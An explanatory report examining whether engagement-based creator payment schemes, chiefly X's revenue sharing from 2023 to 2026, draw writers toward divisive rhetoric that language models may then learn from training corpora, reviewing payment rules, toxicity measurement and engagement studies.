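# How creator payment schemes shape the text that trains persuasive AI

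## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Many social media platforms and some publishers pay the people who supply their content. A creator payment scheme is the rule that sets the payment. Under engagement-based pay, such as X's revenue sharing, creators earn more when a piece gets more engagement, meaning the views, clicks, likes, replies and reposts the platform records. Some of this writing later becomes training data for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can ask these models to write arguments meant to change a reader's mind.

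The claim is that engagement-based pay draws human writers toward divisive rhetoric, and that language models then learn this rhetoric from their text and use it when they persuade. Divisive rhetoric is language that attacks or blames an opposing group, or frames a disagreement as a conflict between groups. The worry about incentives is older than the worry about AI. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, warned of "perverse incentives for divisive content", though they meant rewards of attention, not money.

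The claim has five links.

1. Pay follows engagement: a platform or publisher pays more for pieces that draw more reaction.
2. Engagement favours some rhetoric: divisive writing draws more reaction than comparable writing without the divisiveness.
3. Writers adapt: people who earn from engagement shift toward what earns more, or those who already write that way post more while others give up.
4. Their text enters corpora, the collections of text on which developers train models.
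5. Models learn the style and use it to persuade.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To build one, developers first collect, clean and filter a body of text, called a corpus. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training repeats this step many times across the corpus.

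There is a simple formula for the predictions that would make the training error as small as possible. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives it as a ratio of counts:

probability of a token after a context = (times the token follows that context in the corpus) ÷ (times the context occurs in the corpus)

Suppose the words "the other party wants to" occur 1,000 times in a corpus and "destroy" comes next in 50 of those cases. The ideal prediction for "destroy" is then 5%. Adding 100 posts in which "destroy" always comes next raises it to 150 out of 1,100, or about 14%, whether or not the posts are fair or true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a model in pretraining learns the distribution of language in its corpus, and that any real corpus contains errors and half-truths.

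Real models only partly follow the counts. Izzo compared open research models of up to 12 billion parameters with the counts in their own corpus and found almost perfect agreement for about 20% of the contexts sampled. Most strings of even 20 tokens occur only once in a corpus, so a useful model has to generalise from similar passages. It also generalises style. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that can produce new verse in the manner of English Romantic poetry after training on enough of it.

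The counts also depend on context. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a forum thread means modelling the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. A model trained on many hostile political posts has mainly learned what tends to come next in a hostile political thread, so it need not be hostile on unrelated topics such as recipes. Only a test can settle whether a plain request for a persuasive message on immigration produces the same hostile style.

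After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Marks and colleagues describe this stage as refining one character, the "Assistant", out of the many that the model can already imitate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a model could keep a divisive style it learned in pretraining and use it on request, but not by default. Post-training could also teach a persuasive style on its own, for instance if the people comparing answers like it. We therefore cannot tell from a finished chatbot's style alone which stage produced it.

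The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, 50 or 100 billion more for handling long documents, and then post-training. A billion tokens of social media posts would make up less than 0.02% of that pretraining run. The same billion tokens could be all the text used in continual pretraining, where a developer gives an existing model further next-token training on new text. Developers can also change the proportions through data weighting, which makes some documents count for more than others (filtering a document out gives it a weight of zero). How often a style appears on the web therefore only partly determines how much a model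 is trained on it.

### Divisiveness, toxicity, falsehood and low effort

Divisiveness, toxicity, falsehood and low effort often occur together, and researchers and commentators often treat one as a stand-in for another, but a text can easily have one without the others. "Their party has spent thirty years emptying your pockets" is divisive but contains no rude words. "Your soup is disgusting and so are you" is toxic but sets no group against another. A polite notice with the wrong election date is false but neither divisive nor toxic. "WOW, look at this" is only low effort. A model could learn any of the four without the rest, and a filter built to catch one may miss the others.

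Researchers measure divisiveness in several ways. The simplest is a word list, such as the dictionary of polarized language in *Troll and divide*, which other researchers can apply without much technical skill. These lists detect words without measuring the attitudes behind them. A post can name a rival group without attacking it, so *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, a study of Ukrainian social media, distinguishes mentions of an out-group from hostility toward it.

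A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can take the whole sentence into account. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had a language model check each political post for eight factors, including partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted if it expressed at least four, so a post full of loathing for the other party but with none of the other factors was left out. They separately measured affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust between members of opposing political groups, by asking people how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Because divisive rhetoric is a feature of the text and affective polarization is a feeling in the reader, evidence of one is not, on its own,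 evidence of the other.

Human ratings are usually the standard for checking both kinds of tool, but the raters disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) asked three experts to judge posts on the border between divisive and hateful language, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. Ferrara also took 5,457 posts from state-backed influence campaigns that a detector had flagged for hostile or divisive attacks on an out-group, and sorted them by target. About half attacked people for their identity, and the rest attacked parties and politicians, or states and their foreign policy. Labeling the whole set as hate speech would therefore overstate the amount of hate speech about twofold.

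In most of this research, toxicity means a score from Perspective, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. The score is hard to interpret. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, and that researchers choose their own cut-offs. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5, while others have used 0.7. Agreement between its two human coders on the same judgment was only 0.477, measured by kappa.

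Perspective has well-documented errors, some of them systematic. It scores isolated text, without information about who is speaking to whom. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later researchers found that it over-flags African-American English. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, and when researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. For political writing, the most informative check that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared Perspective with human coding of incivility in tweets from members of Congress. Perspective scored no higher than 0.33 at any cut-off, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. A low toxicity score is poor evidence that a political text is not divisive. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service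 shuts down after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements.

Judging whether a text is false requires some check against the facts. Researchers can verify individual claims, but this is slow and leaves out claims that nobody can settle. They can instead rate whole outlets for reliability, but this misclassifies true stories from unreliable outlets. Writing style alone does not show whether a text is false. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) used a language model to rewrite neutral statements and selected the versions with the highest predicted engagement. Törnberg did not fact-check the results and therefore warns against reading the changes in wording as evidence of misinformation.

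Low effort is the most loosely defined of the four terms. Length is one proxy for it, but this penalises concise writers. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, also tried a semantic measure, in which a language model labelled posts as junk or high quality. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. But the junk category included conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims as well as clickbait phrasing. A model trained on such posts could change because of the falsehoods, the phrasing or both, and there is no way to tell which from the junk label alone.

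### Payment-shaped text and engagement-selected text

Payment-shaped text is text that its author would have written differently, or not at all, without the prospect of pay. Engagement-selected text is text that someone chose for a dataset because it was popular, whether or not anyone paid the author. A paid writer's post that fails to go viral is payment-shaped, but a popularity filter would not select it. If someone adds a joke to a dataset because it has a million likes, the joke is engagement-selected, even if its author wrote it with no thought of pay.

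Selection can change a dataset even if no writer changes a word. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are divisive, and 9% of the divisive posts become popular but only 3% of the others do. A dataset of the popular posts then holds 9 divisive posts and 27 others, so the divisive share rises from 10% to 25%.

The experiment by Xing and colleagues is a clear case of engagement selection. One of their junk datasets held posts from Twitter, now X, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison set held posts with more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Neither selection rule uses information about payment, so training on the two sets can show how short, popular text affects a model, but not whether a payment scheme caused anyone to write that text.

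Writers also respond to attention when they aren't paid. Törnberg treats likes and reposts as something like prices, from which politicians, journalists and activists learn which forms of expression bring a return. Much online text may therefore reflect competition for attention without being payment-shaped. To attribute a change in writing to a payment scheme, one has to show that it goes beyond what visible likes already produce.

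### What evidence each link needs

The link from engagement to pay is the easiest to establish because platforms publish their payment terms. But those terms have to define what counts as engagement. A scheme may pay for impressions (single showings of a post or advertisement to a user), replies or subscriptions, and these can reward different kinds of writing.

To show that engagement favours divisive rhetoric, researchers must compare posts that are otherwise alike. Hostile posts might spread widely only because famous people write them. Törnberg adjusts for follower numbers and time of posting, but cautions that the remaining difference still combines the effects of ranking algorithms, audiences and community norms. Researchers should also study the reaction that earns the writer money, since a style that wins reposts does little for a writer whose platform pays by the impression. Engagement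 also does not show what readers value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, class it as revealed preference, meaning what people do, and contrast it with what people say they want.

Showing that writers adapt to a payment scheme requires a comparison over time, ideally of the same writers before and after the scheme begins, alongside similar writers whom it excludes. Without the second group, a change caused by an election could be mistaken for an effect of pay. Showing that the adapted text entered a training corpus requires knowing how much of the platform's text survived filtering and whether that text dates from before or after payments began. A platform's name in a list of data sources doesn't establish either.

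Testing the last link requires an experiment on models. Researchers would train copies of one model on corpora that differ only in how much of the style they contain, put the copies through the same post-training, and ask each, in ordinary words, for persuasive messages. They would then have to measure both whether the messages changed readers' opinions and whether they worsened readers' feelings toward the other side, because a message can do either without the other.

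A weak link limits the whole claim because the effects multiply. Suppose pay turns 10% of paid writers' posts divisive, and paid writers' posts make up 1% of a corpus. Pay has then altered one document in a thousand, and stronger evidence that models imitate their data would not raise that share. Confidence also multiplies, so if five independent links each have an 80% chance of holding, the full chain has about a 33% chance. If writers did not adapt to pay at all, models might still learn to write divisively from people who did so without being paid to, but a new payment rule would not change what the models learned.

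## How platforms pay writers for attention

Platforms and publishers use five main rules to pay people for text. Four tie pay to attention, and the fifth, reader subscriptions, ties it to the number of people willing to pay the writer.

| Payment rule | What the writer earns |
|---|---|
| Share of display advertising on a website | (ads shown ÷ 1,000) × price per 1,000 ads × writer's share |
| Pay-per-click | clicks × rate per click |
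| Pool divided by engagement | pool × (writer's counted engagement ÷ everyone's counted engagement) |
| Bonus above a threshold | nothing below the threshold; a fixed sum or a rate per view above it |
| Reader subscriptions | subscribers × price × (1 − platform's cut) |

Display advertising pays a writer more when more people open the page and when each visitor scrolls past more ads. Under pay-per-click, earnings depend almost entirely on the headline, because the writer has earned the money before the visitor reads the first sentence.

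When a platform pays writers from a fixed pool, each writer's rate depends on how many views the others get. If the platform divides $100,000 among posts with 100 million counted views, it pays $1 per 1,000 views. If nearly everyone then posts twice as much and total views double, the rate falls to 50 cents, and a writer who keeps to the old pace and gets the same number of views earns half as much. Writers therefore have a reason to post more even when the pool doesn't grow.

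When writers earn their money from subscriptions, a post that infuriates a million strangers earns nothing unless some of them subscribe. This weakens the incentive to reach a large audience, but not necessarily the incentive to be divisive, since some readers may pay a writer who attacks the side they dislike.

### What an hour of writing earns

Suppose a platform pays $1 per 1,000 views. One writer spends four hours on a carefully checked post that gets 20,000 views and earns $20, or $5 an hour. Another spends ten minutes on each post. Each gets 5,000 views and earns $5, so the second writer makes $30 an hour, six times as much as the first, even though each post gets only a quarter of the views.

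These numbers are invented, and a writer who posts every ten minutes will probably not get 5,000 views each time, because the posts compete for the same followers. But the careful post would pay better only if those posts averaged fewer than about 830 views.

A view threshold can favor either writer. If only posts with at least 10,000 views earn money, the fast writer's ten-minute posts earn nothing. Suppose the platform instead requires each account to get 5 million views in three months. Over 13 forty-hour weeks, the careful writer publishes 130 posts, gets 2.6 million views and earns nothing. The fast writer publishes 3,120 posts, gets 15.6 million views and earns $15,600.

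Some platforms also pay a higher rate for content they consider better. In this example, the careful post earns more only if its rate is more than six times the other post's.

| Rule | Careful writer, per hour | Fast writer, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per 1,000 views | $5 | $30 |
| Only posts with 10,000 views or more | $5 | $0 |
| Only accounts with 5 million views in three months | $0 | $30 |
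| Triple rate for careful posts | $15 | $30 |
| Eight times the rate for careful posts | $40 | $30 |

### X's revenue sharing, 2023 to 2026

X, still called Twitter at the launch, ran its revenue sharing scheme from July 2023 to September 2026 and several times changed what it paid for. At first, it paid creators a share of the ad revenue from replies to their posts. One user reported a first payout of almost $25,000, according to Engadget's *Twitter finally begins paying some of its creators* (2023). The first payments covered several months because the owner, Elon Musk, had promised the scheme in February. To qualify, an account initially needed 15 million impressions in three months. X later lowered this to 5 million and cut the minimum payout from $50 to $10, as Search Engine Land reported.

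Under the terms in X's *Ads Revenue Sharing*, writers earned money only when verified users opened the replies to their posts and saw ads there. A post that people read without opening the replies earned nothing, however many views it got. This rewarded any post that made people want to read or join the replies, whether it asked a good question or insulted many people.

In October 2023 X stopped paying for posts corrected through Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to other people's posts. *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that Musk presented this as a warning to creators who spread falsehoods. A divisive opinion could still earn money if it contained no factual error to correct.

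In October 2024, X replaced advertising with subscription revenue as the source of creator payments. Up to 25% of payments for Premium, its paid subscription, would go to creators, according to MediaPost's *X Ends Ad-Revenue Share For Creators, Focuses On Premium User Payouts*. From November 8, creators earned money when Premium subscribers replied to, reposted or liked their posts, according to Net Influencer's *X Ditches Ad-Based Creator Pay For Engagement*. A post could now earn money even if no advertiser wanted to appear beneath it. Creators could still earn money by provoking replies, because angry replies counted too. The rule also gave groups of subscribers a reason to trade replies with each other.

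On January 16, 2026, X announced that it would stop paying creators for replies and would base payments only on impressions from verified users on the Home timeline, the platform's main feed. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, blamed about half of all reply spam on people who gamed the scheme through Telegram groups. He wrote that creators would now "only be rewarded for bangers that make it to Timeline" (PPC Land, 2026). The change ended the direct reward for provoking replies, but an indirect one may have remained. If X's ranking algorithm shows a post to more people because it has many replies, those replies still lead to paid impressions.

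At the same time, X more than doubled the pool and said it might give extra weight to Articles, its format for long posts. It also offered a $1 million prize for the top Article of at least 1,000 words by a US user, judged mainly on Home timeline impressions.

X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* is less definite about the last version of the scheme. It states that Home timeline impressions "carry weight", that views from subscribers on the most expensive plan "may" be worth more than views from those on the cheapest, and that formats "may" have different weights. X did not publish the weights, so creators could not work out in advance what a post would earn, and outside researchers cannot reconstruct what it earned.

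On March 25, 2026, Bier announced that X would give more weight to impressions from a creator's home region when sharing revenue. According to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy*, the aim was to discourage people from "gaming the attention of US or Japanese accounts". X had earlier begun to show where accounts were based, revealing that dozens of pro-Trump accounts were in other countries. The plan would have reduced the reward for writing about another country's politics. It never took effect because Musk paused it within hours, after creators outside the United States objected, according to Net Influencer's *Elon Musk Halts X Plan to Prioritize Local Impressions*.

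Aggregators are accounts that find popular content and post it as their own. Photographers and video producers had complained that large accounts profited from their work this way, according to The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026). On April 11, 2026, Bier announced that X had reduced aggregators' payouts to 60% and would deduct another 20% in the next payment cycle. Impress Watch reported that X also planned to cut pay for habitual clickbait, such as accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post. X did not limit how many people saw these posts, according to eMarketer's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators*.

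Cuts of this size may not change what pays best. In the hourly example, a reduction to 60% takes the fast writer from $30 to $18 an hour, still more than three times what the careful writer earns. The second deduction would leave $12 if the 20% refers to the original payout, or $14.40 if it refers to what remains. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) criticised X more broadly for now penalising behaviour its own pay rules had helped to reward.

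On July 16, 2026, X removed nearly 4,000 accounts from the scheme. Bier announced that day that creators would be removed if they asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied. X also found 1.5 million copied posts in a single payment cycle and said that its changes would return more than $1 million to the original creators, according to Business Today's *Changes on X Creator Revenue Sharing Program*. If all of that money came from those posts, each copy had earned an average of about 67 cents, so creators had to copy many posts to earn much.

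Hutchinson (2026) explained in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X now credited paid impressions on copied content, including text posts, to the person who had first uploaded it. The change moved money from copiers to authors without changing which texts earned the most. An author whose divisive post went viral could now also earn from other people's copies.

X closed its revenue sharing scheme on September 7, 2026. The replacement, described in X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026), pays creators for impressions from Premium users on content the creators made themselves.

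Researchers studying how X's payment scheme affected writing should separate at least three periods. X paid for ads in replies until November 2024, for reactions from subscribers until January 2026, and for Home timeline impressions after that. Provoking an argument was most directly profitable in the first two periods. The changes to the scheme targeted corrected falsehoods, copying, spam and requests for engagement. None lowered the rate for hostility toward an opposing group, although X could still exclude an account that broke its content rules.

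### Which other platforms pay for text

Many of the best-known schemes pay for video. New creators on YouTube need 1,000 subscribers and either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days to share in advertising revenue. In 2025, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program paid for original videos longer than a minute and not for written posts. Speech in these videos can be transcribed, but the schemes pay for viewing.

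In 2025, Facebook, Medium and Reddit each had a scheme that paid for text, but they used different measures. Facebook's Content Monetization programme paid for text posts, photos and videos according to their performance. Meta, which owns Facebook, has since tightened its definition of original content, as eMarketer reported. Medium paid writers out of membership fees, largely according to how long paying members spent reading, with extra for reactions such as replies. Reddit's Contributor Program paid users for receiving "gold", an award that other users buy and give to posts or comments they like.

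These measures reward different things. A provocative headline may win a click or an impression, but on Medium it earned little if members left after the first paragraph. On Reddit, a comment that angered people earned nothing unless someone liked it enough to spend money on it. A partisan audience might still reward an attack on its opponents under either rule.

### A model of quality and attention tricks

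The hourly example treats the number of views as fixed, but views depend on what competing creators do and on what readers will tolerate. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this competition mathematically. In the model, each creator makes one piece of content and decides how much quality and how many "gaming tricks" to put into it. A gaming trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the piece worse for the reader, such as a sensational headline.

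In a simple version of the model, based on Twitter, the trick is offensive language:

engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + (γ × tricks), where γ is at least 0 and less than 1

benefit to the reader = quality − (tricks ÷ tolerance) + baseline

The model uses the number γ to make tricks take less effort than quality, since inserting an insult takes less time than checking a fact. The baseline is the benefit a reader gets from a piece made with no effort. The platform shows each reader the piece with the highest engagement among those whose benefit to that reader is at least zero. A creator receives 1 if their piece is shown and pays the cost of production either way.

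Suppose tolerance and baseline are both 1 and γ is 0.1. A creator can use up to 1 unit of tricks with no quality before readers refuse the piece. With 1.5 units of tricks, the piece needs 0.5 units of quality to keep readers. It then has an engagement of 2 and costs 0.65. The same engagement from quality alone would cost 2, which is more than the creator can win.

Immorlica and colleagues then worked out the equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. If all readers have the same tolerance for tricks and tricks take some effort, pieces with more tricks are at least as high in quality as pieces with fewer, because readers will put up with more tricks in a better piece. If this holds in practice, selecting a platform's better-made posts would not remove the tricks and might increase their share.

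In the simple version of the model, where all readers are identical, the average quality of what people read falls when tricks take more effort. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they put more of their effort into tricks and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform could improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would waste less effort finding out how to game it.

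Readers can end up worse off than they would with random recommendations. In the simple version, this always happens if their baseline is above zero and they all have the same tolerance. When tricks are free, for example, creators add them until the reader's benefit falls to zero. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to add tricks or quality, so readers keep the baseline.

When readers differ in tolerance, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators may each aim at a narrow group of readers, and a small audience justifies only a small investment in quality. The opposite holds when readers are identical. A platform could only approximate ranking by quality, since it cannot observe quality as directly as the model assumes.

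The evidence from real posts is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues, in which 1,730 people rated posts from their feeds. They measured tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. For political posts, it was 0.092 and 0.138, respectively. These correlations are weak, and likes are themselves a form of engagement. The same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes and had nothing to do with quality.

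The model also only partly fits divisive rhetoric. It assumes that every reader dislikes tricks, but some partisans may enjoy an attack on the other side. For them, the attack would raise both engagement and benefit, so the creator would not need to add quality to compensate. Because each creator makes only one piece, the model also omits the advantage of posting often, which determined the outcome in the hourly example.

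### When a platform adds money to attention

Creators in that model want to be shown, and it doesn't matter whether they want it for cash or fame. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) separate the two and ask when an ad-funded platform should use each.

In this model, creators differ in ability, and the quality of a piece is ability multiplied by effort. Attention already benefits creators by bringing sponsorships, sales, influence or satisfaction. The platform decides whose content each viewer sees and how many ads come with it, and it can also pay creators directly. Because viewers have limited patience, the platform cannot sell advertisers the attention it gives to creators.

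The platform therefore looks for the cheapest way to motivate a creator:

cost of the reward = extra attention + (payment ÷ advertising revenue per unit of attention)

Suppose the platform can earn $2 from advertisers for 1,000 views. If another 1,000 views are worth $3 to a creator, the platform should give those views to the creator, since they are worth more than the $2 it loses. For a creator who is already famous, another 1,000 views might be worth only $1. The platform would then do better to pay the $1 in cash and sell the views to advertisers.

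Chen and colleagues show that this reasoning holds for the platform as a whole, provided that viewers lose little by giving their attention and a few technical conditions are met. The platform gives no cash to creators whose content reaches only viewers interested in their subject, because rewarding these creators with attention also benefits the viewers. Cash becomes useful when a creator's content also reaches people who are not interested in the subject. If each additional view is worth no more to a creator than the one before, the platform rewards creators with attention alone up to a single cutoff in ability, then holds attention fixed above that cutoff and uses cash for any further reward.

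This is one reason a platform might reserve payments for large accounts, as X and YouTube do with their thresholds. It also leads to the prediction that when ads become more profitable, the platform will pay top creators more cash and push their content less often to people who do not want it. Laws that make targeted advertising less profitable could have the opposite effect.

Chen and colleagues assume that the platform can observe quality and reward it, so creators in their model cannot gain by gaming the payments. Their result shows when payments are worth adding, but not whether they would make writing more divisive.

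The distinction between attention and money matters for how much a payment rule can change. Chen and colleagues cite a projection that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and 24.4% from platform payouts. These figures cover all kinds of creators, and the shares may differ for people who mainly write. But a creator who loses a platform's payments can still sell an audience to sponsors, and so has a financial reason to keep seeking attention.

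## Which kinds of writing earn attention

Creators can sell attention to sponsors even when a platform pays them nothing, so what they write depends partly on what draws a reaction. Researchers first studied these reactions by counting words. Moral-emotional words carry both a moral judgment and a feeling. In 2017, Brady and colleagues estimated that each additional one in a political post raised sharing by about 20%, a figure that Törnberg cites. Rathje and colleagues then found that mentions of the rival political group predicted sharing especially strongly.

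These are correlations. Rathje and colleagues could not see who shared the posts or how much the platforms' algorithms contributed, and the posts they studied came from the years before the 2020 US election. Milli and colleagues report that attempts to replicate earlier findings on emotion and hostility had mixed results, and they point out that the early studies did not account for whom people follow. If many users choose to follow angry accounts, angry posts will get more engagement even if anger does not increase the engagement any one post gets.

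### Likes, reposts and views

Törnberg compared X with two smaller networks, Bluesky and Mastodon. Bluesky lets users choose among feeds, while Mastodon is a collection of independently run servers that mostly show posts in chronological order. The samples included about 813,000 posts from X, 500,000 from Bluesky and 950,000 from Mastodon, on all subjects, not only politics.

1. Estimate the engagement a post would normally get, given the author's followers and the hour, weekday and month. The attention return is the difference between this and what the post actually got, on a logarithmic scale. A post with 40 reposts where 20 are normal therefore has about the same return as one with 4,000 where 2,000 are normal.
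2. Train a small language model to predict the return from the text alone. Törnberg calls this a reward model.
3. Score up to 300,000 posts per platform on 85 features, such as insults, nuance and personal stories, and check which of them go with a high predicted return. This step adjusts for length, links, punctuation, audience and timing.

The results differ by platform and also by type of reaction.

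| Reaction | Higher predicted return | Lower predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on all three platforms | Personal stories, warmth, respect, compassion, positive emotion | — |
| Reposts on X (posts without links) | Insults, attacks on identity, toxicity | Personal stories, respect, warmth, nuance, reasoning |
| Views on X | Nuance, curiosity, some reasoning | Warmth, positive emotion, respect |
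| Reposts on Bluesky | Neutral tone | Strong emotion |
| Reposts on Mastodon | Reasoning, nuance, collective language, compassion; to a lesser degree, insults and attacks on identity | Personal stories, slightly |

On X, personal stories tend to get likes but not reposts, while insults tend to get reposts but not many views. Combining these counts into a single engagement score hides the difference.

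The associations are small. For reposts on X, the correlations with insults, attacks on identity and toxicity are between 0.107 and 0.123, and the correlation between nuance and views is 0.100. These are correlations with the model's predictions, which correlate at only 0.241 with the actual returns on reposts. Other factors mostly determine whether people repost something. The repost result also excludes the 26% of X posts that contained links. When Törnberg included them, the strongest predictors were links, length and an institutional style of presentation.

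On X and Bluesky, the predicted return rises with toxicity only up to a point. On X, the return for likes, and for likes and reposts combined, peaks at a toxicity score of about 0.14. On Bluesky it peaks near 0.31. Both peaks are well below the usual cut-offs of 0.5 or 0.7. The 1% of X posts with the highest predicted combined return were less toxic than the typical post, with a median score of 0.039 against 0.065. A writer on X who follows these returns would learn to be slightly sharp but not abusive. On Mastodon, the most toxic posts had high predicted returns, but there were few of them.

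In Törnberg's rewriting test, a language model rewrote nine neutral statements in eight styles, and each platform's reward model picked the best version. The gains were small when the rewrites had to stay close to the original meaning, and four to six times as large when the limits were looser. For example, a plain notice that people could comment during a consultation became a post by someone who was submitting a comment because "they can't ignore us if enough voices show up". The winning versions tended to add a speaker, a group to belong to or an opponent.

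Part of this drift comes from the set-up, because five of the eight styles available to the reward model were sensational, angry, conflictual, populist or moralized. Nine statements is also a very small sample. Törnberg calls the method exploratory and does not claim that the wording caused the engagement. Insults may be more common in posts about subjects people repost anyway.

### What ranking algorithms select

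Milli and colleagues controlled for whom people follow by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once, and received 1,730 completed surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order.

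Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli and colleagues reported that 62% of the political tweets it selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the author's political out-group appeared in 46% of the political tweets the algorithm selected and 38% of the chronological ones, so the algorithm increased hostility that was already common among the accounts people had chosen to follow. Its selections also left users feeling worse about the other side than the chronological tweets did, by 0.17 standard deviations.

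When users were asked about each tweet and whether they wanted to see others like it, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's.

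But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers seem to object to divisive rhetoric mainly when they are its target, so paying writers for what readers say they want could still reward such rhetoric. Milli and colleagues also broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. All of these rankings drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, and few of those from the other side may have been civil.

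A later experiment on Bluesky had similar results. Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

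Törnberg found that Bluesky users tend to repost calm, neutral language. Both results can be true because the researchers in the experiment built their own ranking system on top of the same network. What earns attention on a platform can change when the ranking changes, even if the users stay the same. For scale, about 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic and nearly a quarter contained political language, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*.

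Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured angry tweets, while Törnberg found no clear advantage for insults in views on X. These findings could both be true because the studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues looked at the top ten positions in individual feeds in early 2023, and their largest effects were for political tweets. Törnberg counted all recorded views, on all subjects, between October 2023 and September 2025. An angry political post could reach the top of the feeds of people likely to react to it and still get no more views in total than a thoughtful post from an account of the same size.

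### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Ranking studies show what an algorithm selects, but not whether hostile content makes people use a platform more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding toxic content from some users. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks the extension only recorded data. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of the participants, who were not told. It hid anything that a classifier scored above 0.3, a score meant to correspond to three in ten human raters calling the text toxic.

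The extension hid about 7% of the text content and cut the average toxicity users saw by 73%. An index of engagement, which combined time, reactions, posts, ad views and similar measures, fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small change overall. The effects on advertising were larger in percentage terms. Users saw 27% fewer ads a day on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more on other websites, mainly other social media, where the extension hid nothing.

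Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues address the objection that hiding any 7% of a carefully ranked feed might reduce engagement. They respond that the mix of topics barely changed, and that an earlier experiment on Facebook altered what people saw without reducing the time they spent there. They also ran a survey experiment in which they hid nothing. They showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity and let them click through to the comments, for no extra pay. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18%.

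People did not necessarily like what they clicked on. Respondents found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs they would want more money to read others like it. They found a post with swearing but no hatred more entertaining than its cleaner version.

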